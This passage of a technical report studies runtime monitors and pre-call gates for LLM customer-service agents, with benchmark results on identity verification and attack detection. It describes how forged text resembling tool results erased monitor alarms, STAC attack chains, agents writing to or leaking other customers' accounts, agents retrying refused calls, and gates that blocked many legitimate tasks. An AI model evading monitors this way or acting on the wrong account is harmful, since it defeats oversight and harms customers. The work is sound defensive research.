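MonPoly also accepts rules about the future if they have a deadline, such as a rule that the agent must send a receipt within an hour of a refund. It can't report a missing receipt until the hour has passed, so these rules are better for audits than for blocking calls. With a recorded log, MonPoly assumes by default that nothing happens after the last entry. If the recording stops ten minutes after a refund, the monitor may report the receipt as missing even if the agent sent it later.

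### VeriMon, a monitor with a proof

A bug in the monitor could hide a violation. Schneider and colleagues therefore wrote VeriMon, a simplified version of MonPoly's algorithm, in Isabelle/HOL, a program that checks mathematical proofs. They proved that its output matches the meaning of the formula, using about 3,000 lines of definitions and proofs. VeriMon processed roughly 4,000 events per second on a formula with past and future operators, compared with 23,000 for MonPoly's original algorithm. The paper *VeriMon*, by Basin, Dardinier and colleagues, describes how the tool later became more efficient and expressive.

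Schneider and colleagues also ran VeriMon, MonPoly and DejaVu on randomly generated inputs. In some unusual cases, MonPoly and DejaVu gave answers that differed from the standard meaning of the formula. VeriMon's proof does not cover the code that reads the formula and the log, and it cannot show that the log names the right customer.

### Choosing between slicing and tables

| Rule | Slicing | First-order monitor |
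|---|---|---|
| The agent verified the customer whose record it changes | works if each write event names the owner | works with one join |
| One customer per conversation | needs an extended automaton with stored values | compares two tables |
| The agent verified any co-owner | needs an extra account for each group of owners | works with EXISTS |

**Same-customer verification.** Both methods suit this rule. If it is the only rule, a first-order monitor is simpler because it stores only the set of verified customers. If the shop also requires a sequence of steps for each order, slicing fits better because a state machine is easier to write and check than a formula with several nested SINCE operators.

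**One customer per conversation.** A first-order monitor suits this rule because the rule compares two customers. Its negated form is:

```
verified(c) AND (ONCE verified(d)) AND NOT c = d
```

After the agent verifies C1 and then C2, the first table contains C2 and the ONCE table contains C1 and C2. The tables share no variable, so the join produces every combination, (C2, C1) and (C2, C2). The last condition removes (C2, C2), so the monitor reports (C2, C1).

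**Any co-owner verified.** A first-order monitor is better here too, because the extractor doesn't have to invent accounts. When the agent refunds the joint order O5, the ownership table contains (C1, O5) and (C3, O5). If the agent has verified C1, the join keeps the first pair, which clears O5. An order with no owner produces an empty join and remains a violation.

Havelund and colleagues describe slicing as very efficient but less expressive. A shop doesn't need slicing's extra speed. Kekatos and colleagues report that MonPoly processed between 52,000 and 179,000 events per second on a log of 357 time points, using 8 to 14 MB of memory. For larger jobs, developers can combine slicing with MonPoly. In a project with Google, researchers split a log of more than 26 billion events into parts and ran MonPoly on each part.

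### Replaying recorded attacks

Kekatos and colleagues tested such rules by replaying recorded agent runs through MonPoly. They took 6,680 attacked and 123 benign runs by GPT-4o, a model from 2024, from AgentDojo and used the benchmark's own labels to identify which attacks had succeeded. They also replayed 483 STAC attack chains, in which the agent makes a series of apparently harmless calls before a harmful final step.

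The first five rules were generic and required an approval before a risky type of action, such as a deletion, a payment or an email. They flagged 71.8% of the STAC chains (95% interval 67.7 to 75.7) and 70.1% of the 1,931 successful AgentDojo attacks. They also flagged 36 of the 123 benign runs (29.3%, 95% interval 22.0 to 37.8). AgentDojo's runs contain no approvals, so the rules flagged every risky action, and a list of risky tool names would have given the same results.

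MonPoly, VeriMon, DejaVu and the researchers' own monitor all flagged the same 347 STAC chains. Their agreement is good evidence that they evaluated the rules correctly, but it cannot reveal extraction errors because all four used events from the same extractor.

Kekatos and colleagues found such an error. Their extractor recognised approvals by looking for certain strings in tool names. One of these, "ack" (short for "acknowledge"), also occurs in "slack", so a call that invited a user to Slack counted as an approval and suppressed every later alarm in that run. After they fixed the list, detection on AgentDojo's Slack tasks rose from 40.3% to 63.9%. A shop with a small, fixed set of tools can avoid this by listing each tool by its exact name.

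### Binding the rule to the payee

The next set of rules compared data across events. In AgentDojo's banking tasks, the new rule flagged a transfer only if the payee had never appeared as a sender or recipient in earlier account data:

```
transfer(p) AND NOT (ONCE known_payee(p))
```

In the workspace tasks, a similar rule flagged an email only if its recipient had not appeared in a contact field of an earlier tool result. The table gives 95% intervals in brackets.

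| Tasks | Rule | Successful attacks flagged | Benign runs flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Banking | generic payment rule | 79.2% (75.7–82.3) | 44.0% (26.7–62.9) |
| Banking | unknown payee | 70.0% (66.1–73.6) | 24.0% (11.5–43.4) |
| Workspace | generic export rule | 42.5% (38.3–46.8) | 15.2% (7.6–28.2) |
| Workspace | unknown recipient | 39.2% (35.1–43.5) | 10.9% (4.7–23.0) |

The attack rates are based on 576 successful banking attacks and 518 successful workspace attacks, but there were only 25 benign banking runs and 46 benign workspace runs. The fall from 44.0% to 24.0% represents a drop from 11 benign banking runs to 6. In return, the banking rule missed 53 attacks that the generic rule had caught.

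Kekatos and colleagues also pooled the benign runs of all the models in AgentDojo. The data-bound rules removed 75 alarms from 700 banking runs and 37 from 1,376 workspace runs. They could not have added any, because they fire only where the generic rules also fire, so the paper's very small p-values for this reduction are little evidence of its size. Across 22 sets of banking runs from different models, firing on benign runs fell by a median of 8 percentage points, compared with 20 for GPT-4o.

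The generic payment rule flagged every payment, and binding it to the payee excused some of them. For customer verification, binding makes the rule stricter instead. The order-only rule accepts every write after the first lookup, and binding it to the order's owner rejects some of those writes. The some-owner rule also rejects everything that the order-only rule rejects, so it should catch more wrong-account writes but can't reduce false alarms.

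An alarm also means something different in the two settings. People often have good reasons to pay someone new, so an unknown payee is only a warning sign, whereas a refund on an unverified customer's order is itself a violation of the retail policy. The percentages in the table therefore don't predict how an identity monitor would perform. The technique of comparing a value in a write with one from an earlier result does carry over, and it still depends on what the trace records.

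### What recorded traces leave out

Kekatos and colleagues counted how many runs or records contained the information needed by rules that compare data across events. Their count included R-Judge, a set of 571 labelled agent records.

| Information | AgentDojo | STAC | R-Judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit approval | 0% | 1.2% | 0.4% |
| Recipient or payee | 38.8% | 58.4% | 5.8% |
| Object acted on | 36.4% | 34.2% | 47.3% |
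| User's confirmation | 4.6% | 16.4% | 0% |
| Real timestamps | none | none | none |
| Structured state before and after | none | none | none |
| Whether the action is reversible | none | none | none |

Because no recorded run had timestamps, the researchers tested time limits on logs they had written. With a 24-hour limit, for example, MonPoly accepted an export 12 hours after the user's consent and rejected the same export after 48 hours. These tests show that the operators work, but they don't measure how often agents break such rules.

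Adding an approval field would not help AgentDojo, because each run contains a single user message and the user has no chance to answer a proposal from the agent. τ-bench conversations average 7.08 user turns. In 52.5% of 1,980 recorded conversations, the user gave explicit permission before a call that changed a record. None of τ-bench's 26 tools records an approval, so an extractor has to find the permission in the user's messages.

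The researchers propose that every event record twelve fields. For the identity duty, a shop could use them as follows:

| Field | Use in the shop |
|---|---|
| `timestamp` | checks how old a verification is |
| `actor` | shows which agent made the call |
| `tool`, `action` | separate lookups, other reads and writes |
| `object` | identifies the order or profile |
| `recipient` | identifies who receives a refund or parcel |
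| `source` | shows where a value came from |
| `approval_id` | links a write to the customer's "yes" |
| `session_id` | keeps conversations apart |
| `state_before`, `state_after` | show what the write changed |
| `trust_domain` | separates company records from text that a customer or outsider wrote |

The software that runs the tools already has this information when the agent makes a call, so recording it takes little extra work. But the schema has no separate field for the verified customer or the record's owner, and the owner is recorded only if the `state_before` snapshot includes it. A shop should add both fields, since the identity rule compares them.

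*One Monitor Does Not Fit All* (Ferrando, 2026) gives a general test for whether a log is detailed enough. If a rule accepts one trace and rejects another, the monitor must receive different events for the two. Without a task identifier, for example, the monitor cannot distinguish an approval for one task from an approval for another.

Leaving out events that seem irrelevant can also change a verdict. If the extractor drops the customer's messages, the silence limit wrongly rejects refunds to customers who have been chatting the whole time. Ferrando describes the opposite problem for limits that count events instead of minutes, where dropping events makes an old approval look more recent.

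### Accepting a value only from a lookup

A monitor can wrongly treat untrusted text in a trace as evidence. To prevent this, Kekatos and colleagues accept a value only if it comes from the result of a lookup that the agent issued, which excludes text that only looks like a tool result.

In the shop, the extractor can use the identifier that each call shares with its result. Let lookup(i) be a call to a customer lookup with identifier i, and let result(i, c) be a result that names customer c. The extractor may emit verified(c) only when this formula is true:

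```
EXISTS i. result(i, c) AND (ONCE lookup(i))
```

The identifiers must come from the software that runs the tools, because the model could otherwise write both the call and its supposed result. Events of the form owns(c, r) should also come from that software, using an ownership query instead of the customer lookup.

The researchers tested the remedy by adding misleading text to runs that the payee and recipient rules had flagged. The most effective text removed the alarm in 94.0% of 403 banking runs and 99.0% of 203 workspace runs under the original rules, but in none with the remedy. The remedy did not change the share of ordinary successful attacks that the rules flagged or the number of benign alarms, so a team that tested only on ordinary recordings would see no difference between the safe and unsafe rules.

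The result applies only to the kind of attack tested. The remedy does not help if an attacker can forge a matching lookup or has compromised the tool that answers it, or if a genuine lookup returns the wrong customer.

Kekatos and colleagues suggest further conditions that they could not test because the recordings lacked the necessary fields. One requires a trusted contact to have existed before the session began. A shop could similarly ignore any ownership link created during the conversation. Another requires an approval to specify the exact payee and amount. For a refund, the approval would specify the order, the amount and where the money goes.

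### When one agent verifies and another acts

So far, all events have been ordered in a single trace. Some companies may use one agent to verify customers and another to issue refunds, with messages passing between them. The order of events in a central log can then fail to reflect what each agent knew when it acted. Ferrando's system uses the order in which events reach the monitor and does not reconstruct the order across machines. If the customer was verified before the refund but the refund event arrives first, a monitor that relies on arrival order reports a violation that never happened.

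Bollig (2026), in *Causal Past Logic for Runtime Verification of Distributed LLM Agent Workflows*, bases each decision on the events that the deciding agent could know about. These are its own earlier events and those it has learned of through messages, directly or through other agents. Bollig's example is an agent that merges a code change only if the latest test result it has seen concerns the same version of the code and is still a pass. For refunds, a similar condition would be:

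```
is_owner(@Verifier.customer, order) AND
@Verifier((NOT status = pending AND NOT status = revoked)
  SINCE status = verified)
```

Here `@Verifier` refers to the verifying agent's latest event that the refund agent has information about. The first line checks that the verified customer owns the order, and the rest checks that the verification is still valid. When the verifier starts on a new customer, it updates the customer field and sets the status to "pending" in one step, so an earlier customer's verification can't carry over.

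To evaluate this condition, each agent keeps a vector clock, which is a list of how many events it knows about from every agent. Each message it sends includes this list and the latest values it has. The receiver compares the counts and keeps the newer information for each agent. Bollig proved in Lean that the answer each agent computes matches the formal meaning of the condition.

Suppose the verifier confirms C1 and informs the refund agent, then revokes the verification because of a fraud warning. If the revocation message has not arrived, the refund agent still has a valid verification on file and refunds O7. A monitor that processes a central log in the order messages were sent would reach the revocation before the refund and reject the refund. The refund agent followed the rule based on the information it had, but the shop may still lose the money. For high-stakes writes, the refund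 tool should check the current verification status in the company's records.

The condition also uses only the verifier's latest state. If the verifier moves on to C2 before the refund agent acts, and the refund agent learns of this, the condition compares C2 with the owner of O7 and blocks C1's legitimate refund. Bollig handles simultaneous reviews by using separate reviewing agents or keeping a separate state for each review. A shop can likewise keep a separate verification state for each conversation.

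## Checking that the verification found the right person

Every rule so far depends on the verified event being correct. If the lookup returns the wrong account, even a correct monitor can approve everything the agent does next.

In the earlier example, customers C1 and C2 have the same name and zip code. C1 asks about "my last order", the lookup returns C2, and the agent writes to C2's order, O9. The some-owner rule misses this violation, and so does the one-customer rule, because only C2 appears in the trace. If C1 had instead given the number of their own order, O7, the same bad lookup would have caused a false alarm, with the monitor rejecting the write to O7 because the trace contains only verified(C2).

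### Identification, authentication and authorisation

"Verified" can mean three things. Identification finds a person's record. Authentication shows that the caller is that person. Authorisation determines whether that person may take a particular action.

NIST, the US government's standards institute, distinguishes identification, authentication and authorisation. Its *Glossary* defines an identifier as data that belongs to only one entity in a given context. In authentication, a person proves control of something tied to an account, such as a password or a cryptographic key. Authorisation means deciding to grant access.

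A τ-bench lookup by name and zip code can at most identify a customer. According to NIST's *Digital Identity Guidelines* (2025), a service that enrols people should first establish that a claimed identity belongs to exactly one of the people it serves. The τ-bench lookup returns the first customer who matches, without checking for others. This does no harm in the released data because no two of the 500 customers share both a name and a zip code.

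The lookup does not authenticate the customer. The volume on authentication in NIST's *Digital Identity Guidelines* (2025) lists what a service may accept at the lowest of three levels: passwords, codes from a list the customer holds, secrets sent over a separate channel, one-time passwords and cryptographic keys. Names, zip codes and street addresses are not on the list, and anyone who has seen a parcel label addressed to the customer knows all three. An email address identifies a customer better because it usually belongs to one account, but typing it doesn't prove control of the mailbox.

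The entity-bound rule handles authorisation. It determines whether a record may be changed for the customer in the verified event, but it can't correct a mistake in that event.

### Adding a customer with the same name

Zhao and colleagues tested how often a wrong match leads to a wrong write. They added a second customer to each of the 87 τ-bench retail tasks whose instructions give a zip code and no email address. The new customer had the requester's name, city and zip code but a different street, email address, payment methods and orders. Thirteen agents built on earlier models ran all the tasks, with another language model playing the customer.

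The released lookup returns the first match, so the researchers ran each task both with the added customer stored before the requester and with that customer stored after. They also varied what the simulated customer knew. In 59 of the 87 tasks, the original instructions give only a name and a zip code, which cannot tell the two accounts apart. In a second version, the simulated customer also knew the requester's street address and gave it if the agent asked.

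They compared four lookups:

- The released lookup returns the first match and does not mention the other.
- The complete lookup returns the identifiers of both customers.
- The masked lookup returns both identifiers with part of each house number hidden, as in "7** Elm Avenue".
- The street check returns an error if several customers match, and asks for a street address. It returns an identifier only once the address matches exactly one of them.

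The table shows percentages of 1,131 conversations for each lookup and storage order. "Average" means the average of the two orders. A data leak is a message that shows the customer a value found only in the other customer's records, such as an email address or an order number. The researchers counted mentions of the other customer's street name separately, using only the tasks where the requester's own records lack that name.

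| Customer knows the street | Lookup | Added customer stored | Wrong-account writes | Data leaks | Other street named | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| not told | released, no added customer | | | | | 64.7 |
| not told | released | first | 23.2 | 92.7 | 16.7 | 10.2 |
| not told | released | second | 0 | 0 | 0 | 66.6 |
| not told | complete | average | 5.1 | 39.3 | 15.2 | 49.5 |
| yes | released, no added customer | | | | | 66.0 |
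| yes | released | first | 25.8 | 92.0 | 28.1 | 11.8 |
| yes | released | second | 0 | 0 | 0.2 | 65.0 |
| yes | complete | average | 4.2 | 30.1 | 11.1 | 54.9 |
| yes | masked | average | 0.9 | 7.6 | 63.7 | 64.5 |
| yes | street check | | 0 | 0 | 0 | 66.5 |

With the released lookup, the difference in results came entirely from the order in which customers were stored. When the lookup returned the wrong customer, agents leaked data in nearly all conversations and wrote to that customer's account in about a quarter. In most of the conversations with a wrong write, the agent never questioned the account. Wrong writes might have been more common if the added customer's account had contained orders like the ones the requester asked about.

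Newer models did little better. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 sol each ran 40 of the tasks with the wrong customer stored first. Claude Opus 5.5 made 11 wrong-account writes and GPT-6.1 sol made 7. More reasoning didn't help much either. The open model gpt-oss-120b wrote to the wrong account without questioning it in 19 of 87 conversations at low reasoning effort and in 15 at high effort.

The complete lookup prevented most wrong writes, including all of those by the two newer models. For customers who knew their street, wrong-account writes fell to 4.2%, from an average of 12.9% over both storage orders with the released lookup. But agents often opened both profiles to tell the customers apart and then repeated details from the wrong one.

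When the simulated customer had the original instructions and the added customer came first, agents using the complete lookup still made 86 wrong-account writes, 67 of them after asking the customer about the account. A language model labelled the customers' replies in those 67 cases. The customer had confirmed the agent's choice in 36 and given a detail of the wrong account in 28, and the reply was inconclusive in 3. The simulated customer had no email address and often picked one that the agent had just listed, so a "yes" to a choice the agent offers is poor evidence of identity.

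The masked lookup nearly eliminated wrong writes, but agents read the options aloud, which revealed the other customer's street in almost two thirds of conversations.

### What the street check does and does not prove

The street check allowed no wrong-account writes or leaks. With a truthful customer who knows the street, this follows from the design, because the agent never receives the other account. Completion is therefore the more useful measurement. It was 66.5%, against 66.0% with one customer, and the 95% interval for the difference was −4.2 to +5.1 points. No agent fell more than six points below its one-customer rate.

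Zhao and colleagues changed two things at once. The tool's response now identifies the detail that separates the customers, and the tool withholds both accounts until that detail matches. They did not test whether telling an agent to ask for the street would work equally well with the complete lookup. They also did not test what happens when a customer lies about the street or doesn't know it.

The street check also doesn't authenticate the user. If only one customer matches, the tool still returns the account given only a name and zip code. If two match, a thief who knows the street can access the account. In both cases the monitor receives a verified event for a real customer, and nothing in that event indicates a violation.

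### Why an agent cannot act on a hidden difference

Suppose that in shop A, C2 is the only customer with a certain name and zip code, and C2 asks to cancel the last order. In shop B, customers C1 and C2 share that name and zip code, C1 makes the same request in the same words, and the lookup returns C2. Suppose also that every tool the agent may use to read records returns the same results in both shops.

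The agent's first move depends only on the request and its instructions, which are the same. If it calls the lookup, it gets the same result, so its next move has the same probabilities too. Repeating this step shows that the agent is equally likely in both shops to cancel O9 before asking a question. Let a(A) and a(B) be those two probabilities. Zhao and colleagues prove that a(A) = a(B) for any agent, however capable. If the results differ slightly, then:

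```
|a(A) - a(B)| <= D
```

Here D is the largest difference between the two shops in the probability of any set of transcripts.

The same reasoning applies to any check that uses only what the agent could already read, whether the check is a line in the prompt, a second model or a gate. If such a check lowers the chance of a cancellation by 30 percentage points in shop B, where cancelling is wrong, it lowers the chance equally in shop A, where cancelling is right. To do better, the check needs information the agent did not have. For example, the extractor could query the customer table and count how many accounts match the name and zip code.

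Experiments support this. Zhao and colleagues added a prompt line telling agents not to choose for the user when a description fits several records. They tested it on 36 earlier agents, which handled simple requests, such as cancelling a named passenger's flight, using a lookup that returned only the first match. For 23 agents, the line cut the rate of acting by more than 20 points even when only one record existed. With the line, no agent's rate differed by more than 9 points between cases with one record and cases with two.

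In the shop, the prompt line reduced the number of conversations with wrong-account writes only from 262 to 240 of 1,131. With a fixed note in the lookup's result warning that other customers may also match, there were 237. The note is the same whether or not another customer matches, so the agent can't use it to distinguish the two cases.

Under a stricter instruction, a lookup with this note did not authenticate anyone until the customer gave information that singled out one account. The two newer models then made no writes at all, so none went to the wrong account. When only one customer matched, they completed 2 of 80 tasks, down from 67 of 80.

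### When the tool does show the difference

A tool can report that a second record exists without listing it. In the tests with simple requests, 23 of the 36 earlier agents still acted in more than half of their runs when the search returned one record and a count of two. When the search listed both records, only 6 did. Three newer models, Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6.1 sol and GPT-6 astra, opened the second record every time they saw the count and never acted before asking. These models had trouble mainly when the search returned only the first match with no sign of another, and in that case they acted in 93% to 100% of runs.

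Zhao and colleagues also surveyed 418 lookup tools. Of the tools from general agent software that cap their results, 85 (about 40%) didn't indicate that more records might exist. For 73 of these, the underlying service did report this, but the tool dropped it. Most of the 85 return at least ten records, though, so they would still show both customers if two matched. Only four tools in the survey clearly returned just the first match for a detail that several records can share, and three of those came from benchmarks. The researchers chose the tools by hand, so the survey can't show how common the fault is in real shops. The wrong-write rate of about a quarter applies only when two customers match and the lookup returns the wrong one.

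Agents can also miss a conflict in plain view. Lyu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *KC-Bench*, wrote 93 retail tasks in which the customer gives an email address that matches an account and a name that does not. The policy requires the email address, name and zip code to agree before the agent discloses or changes anything. An agent succeeds if it points out the conflict and neither reveals nor changes protected data. After human checks, the success rates included:

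| Model | Success |
|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 73.1% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 65.2% |
| GLM-5.2 | 62.0% |
| GPT-5.1 | 50.5% |
| MiniMax-M3 | 38.0% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 11.8% |

Lyu and colleagues report that agents missed a completely different name as often as a similar one. None of the models tested was among the strongest available by late 2026, so the scores may understate what current agents can do. Every customer in the test also has at least one detail that doesn't match, so an agent that challenged everyone could score well.

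Software can compare these fields exactly, and Lyu and colleagues recommend doing so in the tool or the service behind it. A lookup that returns an identifier only if both the email address and the name match would stop this conflict before any verified event exists. It would also reject customers who have changed their name or use a nickname, so the shop would need another way to help them.

### The cost of stopping to ask

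A developer can leave the lookup unchanged and instead put a gate in front of the tools that makes the agent ask whenever the target is unclear. Suresh Babu and Indukuri (2026), in *Entity Binding Failures in Tool-Augmented Agents*, tested this on 60 tasks involving email, calendars, documents, customer records and issue tickets. In one task, the user says "email Alex about the launch" and the agent has to pick the right Alex. Five models each ran every task with six methods, for 1,800 runs.

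Four of the methods required the agent to act. One had it act directly, two filtered its list of tools, either by relevance or by the current state of the task, and one gave it a list of candidate records. The other two methods were gates that let the agent stop and ask. The confidence gate allows an action only if the best candidate's score exceeds a threshold and beats the second-best score by a set margin. The stricter gate also requires recorded evidence for the choice. In practice, both gates relied on prompts that told the model to compare candidates, not on measured probabilities.

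| Method | Completed | Wrong entity | Stopped or asked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct action | 74.0% | 26.0% | 0% |
| Tools filtered by relevance | 75.0% | 24.0% | 1.0% |
| Tools filtered by task state | 74.3% | 25.7% | 0% |
| Candidate records supplied | 74.0% | 26.0% | 0% |
| Confidence gate | 31.7% | 0% | 68.3% |
| Gate with recorded evidence | 26.0% | 0% | 74.0% |

No run used the wrong tool, so a test that checked only the choice of tool would have given every method a perfect score.

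The published percentages imply that five tasks had no single right answer and eight depended on dates or times. These 13 tasks account for 65 of the 78 errors under direct action. The agent was bound to fail the five tasks with no single right answer because the method did not let it ask for clarification. Name collisions caused errors in 20% of runs, but collisions between customer accounts caused none under any method. The 24% to 26% figure is therefore weak evidence of how often an agent would pick the wrong customer.

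The gates also stopped runs far more often than necessary. The confidence gate stopped 205 of 300 runs, and only 25 of those came from tasks with no right answer. Compared with direct action, it prevented 78 errors but also 127 correct completions. Suresh Babu and Indukuri report no unnecessary questions, but their measure covers only the tasks they labelled unambiguous.

The loss of completed tasks is probably overstated, because each run ended when the agent asked a question and nobody answered. In Zhao and colleagues' street check, the customer could answer, and the agent completed tasks at its usual rate. Asking a question does little harm if the customer knows the answer and the tool can check it.

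### Choosing lookup and verification tools

A developer can use the following procedure to decide which tool results should produce a verified event:

1. List every tool that could produce the event, and note whether it finds an account or proves that the caller controls it. A lookup by name and zip code only finds an account. A password or a one-time code proves control.

2. Test each lookup with two customers who share the details it uses. Store the wrong customer first, then second. In Zhao and colleagues' experiment, a test with the wrong customer second would have found almost nothing. Reject any lookup that returns one account without reporting the other.

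3. If the company can't change a faulty lookup, let the extractor count the matching accounts in the customer table. It should emit verified(c) only if the count is one. In the example at the start of this section, the count is two, so there is no verified event and the monitor rejects the write to O9.

4. When several accounts match, use a tool that asks for another detail and checks it on the server. The customer must supply the detail without seeing the candidates. A parent and child with the same name may also share a street, so the tool should return an error if the new detail still matches both.

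5. Check that all the details the customer gave belong to the same account. Do this inside the tool, since an agent may overlook a mismatch.

6. Record the method in the event, as in verified(c, m), and use covers(m, r) to decide which writes it permits. For example, a shop could let a name and zip code unlock no writes at all and require a one-time code for refunds. This is stricter than the τ²-bench policy. The code must go to a phone number that was on the account before the conversation, or a thief could supply their own. A login before the chat also works, especially if the tools take the account from the session.

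7. Decide when the verification expires. NIST recommends ending a session after at most an hour without activity at its middle level of authentication and 15 minutes at its highest. These figures are a starting point for the silence limit in the monitor's rule.

8. Measure wrong-account writes, data leaks and completed tasks together. An agent that refuses everyone makes no wrong writes. Include honest customers who have moved house or can't remember which address the shop holds, and give them a route to a human.

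## Stopping a mismatched call before it runs

Suppose the lookup found the right customer, C1, but the agent then proposes a refund on C2's order, O9. A gate that checks the call before it runs can still prevent the refund. Developers can't count on their agent framework to do this by default. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites an audit of three frameworks, which found that all three controlled which tools an agent could use, but none checked the values in each call by default.

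### Five responses to a bad call

| Response | What happens to refund(O9) | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Log it | the refund runs and a reviewer sees it later | the money may be gone |
| Refuse it | the agent learns only that the call did not run | the agent repeats the call or gives up |
| Refuse it and explain | the agent also learns which rule failed | the message reveals C2's data or suggests a way round the rule |
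| Propose corrected arguments | the gate suggests an order that C1 owns | C1 gets a refund on the wrong order |
| Hand over to a person | an employee decides | staff time, and a wait for honest customers |

If a call would write to another customer's record, the gate should block it and return the reason, then hand over to a person if the agent or customer keeps trying. Logging mismatched calls without blocking them suits a trial period, when developers want to see how often a new rule flags legitimate calls.

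Refusing a call can also cause harm if an earlier write has already run. Suppose the agent cancels C1's order O7 so that it can change O9 instead, and the gate then refuses the change. C1 has lost O7 without getting the change to O9. *AgentLTL* (Elkoussy and Perez, 2026) warns that stopping halfway through a procedure can leave records inconsistent. When several writes belong together, the gate should check all of them before the first one runs.

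### How LeanGuard decides

LeanGuard, the system that Sankar and colleagues built, sits between the agent and its tools. For each proposed call, it takes a snapshot of the company's records and works out the facts that the policy needs. A policy has three kinds of rules. Permits list what the agent may do at all, requirements add conditions, and forbids rule actions out. LeanGuard combines them as follows:

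```
allow = at least one permit holds
        AND every applicable requirement holds
        AND no applicable forbid holds
        AND every part of the check ran without an error
```

In the retail policy, the predicate `retail.order_owner` checks whether the order belongs to the authenticated customer. After verified(C1), it is true for O7 and false for O9. The agent can't change the result by claiming that C1 owns O9, because LeanGuard uses only the snapshot and its own record of earlier events. It never treats text inside a tool result as evidence.

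LeanGuard has the operators PREVIOUS, ONCE and SINCE for rules about the past. A rule writer can restrict each one to events that share a customer, a conversation or a resource. Suppose a rule requires the event just before a write to be a read of the same order, and the agent reads order O7, reads order O8 and then writes to O7. Without a restriction, PREVIOUS refers to the read of O8 and the rule fails. When restricted to events about O7, PREVIOUS refers to the read of O7 and the rule holds. Trace slicing achieves the same result by grouping the events before checking the rule.

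The telecom policy also has a rule called `stable_identity`, which stopped 21 calls. Sankar and colleagues describe it as stricter than the benchmark's own policy. They class it as a rule about the order of events but don't state its condition. Judging by its name, it probably stops an agent from switching customers during a conversation, much like the one-customer rule. They mention no such rule in their summary of the retail policy, even though the shop forbids its agents to help a second customer.

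### What LeanGuard stopped and what it cost

Sankar and colleagues ran five Qwen models, with 0.8 to 27 billion parameters, on 278 τ²-bench tasks. Each model attempted every task under three conditions: no guard, a guard that refused calls without explanation, and a guard that named the failed rule and gave a hint when it refused. The table shows the share of tasks completed.

| Tasks | No guard | Bare refusal | Refusal with explanation |
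|---|---|---|---|
| Retail | 73.9% | 65.3% | 66.0% |
| Airline | 68.8% | 68.0% | 71.2% |
| Telecom | 73.3% | 73.0% | 75.8% |
| All | 72.7% | 68.9% | 70.9% |

Overall, task completion fell by 1.8 points with explanations, which could be chance (p = 0.21), and by 3.8 points with bare refusals, which probably isn't (p = 0.007). The retail row is more relevant to a shop, and there task completion fell by 7.9 points even with explanations. Part of that loss may come from a retail rule on repeated changes to an order, which is also stricter than the benchmark's policy and stopped 158 calls.

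Without the guard, agents executed at least 33 calls that the policy forbids, in 28 of 1,390 conversations. Of these calls, 17 broke a rule about the order of events, 14 broke a rule about the state of a record, and 3 broke a prohibition, with one call counted twice. None of the 33 broke an ownership rule. With the guard, no forbidden call ran, as the design guarantees.

The 268 stopped calls on resources the customer did not own therefore don't represent 268 prevented wrong-account writes. They come from both guarded versions together, and an agent that repeats a refused call adds to the count each time. Most of them also come from the telecom and airline tasks:

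| Rule | Calls stopped |
|---|---|
| Telecom, owner of the details requested | 104 |
| Airline, owner of the reservation | 99 |
| Telecom, customer | 25 |
| Retail, owner of the order | 18 |
| Airline, owner of the profile | 16 |
| Retail, owner of the profile | 7 |
| Telecom, owner of the phone line | 7 |

The rows add up to more than 268 because a call can break several rules. This overlap makes the retail figure hard to interpret. The rule that the agent must authenticate the customer first also stopped 18 retail calls. A call made before any lookup would probably break both rules, because there would be no authenticated customer for the order to belong to. The two sets of 18 could be largely the same calls, and a rule that checks only the sequence of calls would have stopped those too.

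These results show that an ownership check works inside a running agent, but they are weak evidence of how often it is needed, because τ²-bench customers seldom ask about other people's orders. Some customers in Agent-C's adversarial tasks do, so those tasks test the identity duty more directly.

### How MENTOR keeps one check from licensing another

Anand, Chatzi and colleagues (2026), in *MENTOR*, describe a gate for agents that follow a written procedure, such as a company's rules for booking travel. Their example manual requires the agent to check the distance between two cities before it books a trip between them. In the notation used above, the rule is:

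```
FORALL x, y. booked(x, y) IMPLIES (ONCE checked_distance(x, y))
```

MENTOR tracks each pair of cities separately, so checking Toronto to Chicago does not allow the agent to book Toronto to Montreal. The entity-bound rule likewise tracks each customer separately.

To get this separation, the rule writer has to supply a test for each kind of event that compares the call's arguments with x and y. If the writer leaves the test out, MENTOR treats it as true, and any distance check satisfies the rule for every route. In the shop, the same omission would make an entity-bound rule check only the sequence of calls, without producing an error.

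MENTOR builds its gate in advance. A team of language models translates the manual into temporal formulas and argument constraints. Ordinary software then turns the formulas into a game in which the agent chooses a call and the outside world determines the result. At each position in the game, the software marks the calls that would make it impossible to comply with the manual and the calls that would bring the task closer to completion. MENTOR can therefore block a call and name one that would help. It also prevents the agent from finishing while a required step is missing, unless the agent has reached a preset number of calls.

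The argument constraints apply to the values within a call. In the example, the agent may book business class only if the user has an urgent reason and no economy seat is left. A solver checks the proposed value and, if that value fails, searches for one that passes.

Anand and colleagues tested MENTOR on tasks that include adapted retail and airline tasks from τ²-bench. The table shows how likely an agent was to complete a task correctly in all five attempts, with standard errors of 5 to 8 points.

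| Tasks | GPT-5.4 mini alone | with MENTOR | Claude Haiku 4.5 alone | with MENTOR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retail | 21% | 40% | 23% | 26% |
| Airline | 34% | 61% | 55% | 64% |

The gains for GPT-5.4 mini are large, but Claude Haiku 4.5's gain on retail tasks could be due to chance. Small open models gained more on another benchmark's banking tasks, where Qwen3-8B's score rose from 37% to 80%. The scores cover whole procedures, so they don't show how many of the prevented errors involved the wrong customer. Anand and colleagues say that MENTOR doesn't suit settings where the agent has to talk to people, so it can't be used unchanged in a customer service chat.

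### What the refusal should say

Agents often try again when a call is refused without explanation. When Sankar and colleagues followed agents to their next attempt at the same action, 30% of unexplained refusals led to exactly the same call, compared with 22% of explained ones. Explanations also cut the total number of blocked calls from 983 to 719. The share of refused actions that agents later carried out after meeting the missing requirement rose from 5.5% to 9.1%.

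Zheng, Long and colleagues (2026), in *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe*, tested the wording more closely. They studied agents that change computing infrastructure, such as an agent that restarts a job or grants somebody a role. After a gate had blocked a change that was no longer safe, four small models received one of four notices and decided whether to try again:

| Notice | Agents that tried the unsafe change again |
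|---|---|
| The record's version changed, with a possibly outdated copy of the record | 48.2% |
| The record's version changed, with the true current record | 26.6% |
| A precondition failed, with the true current record | 5.2% |
| The exact condition that failed, with the value found | 1.6% |

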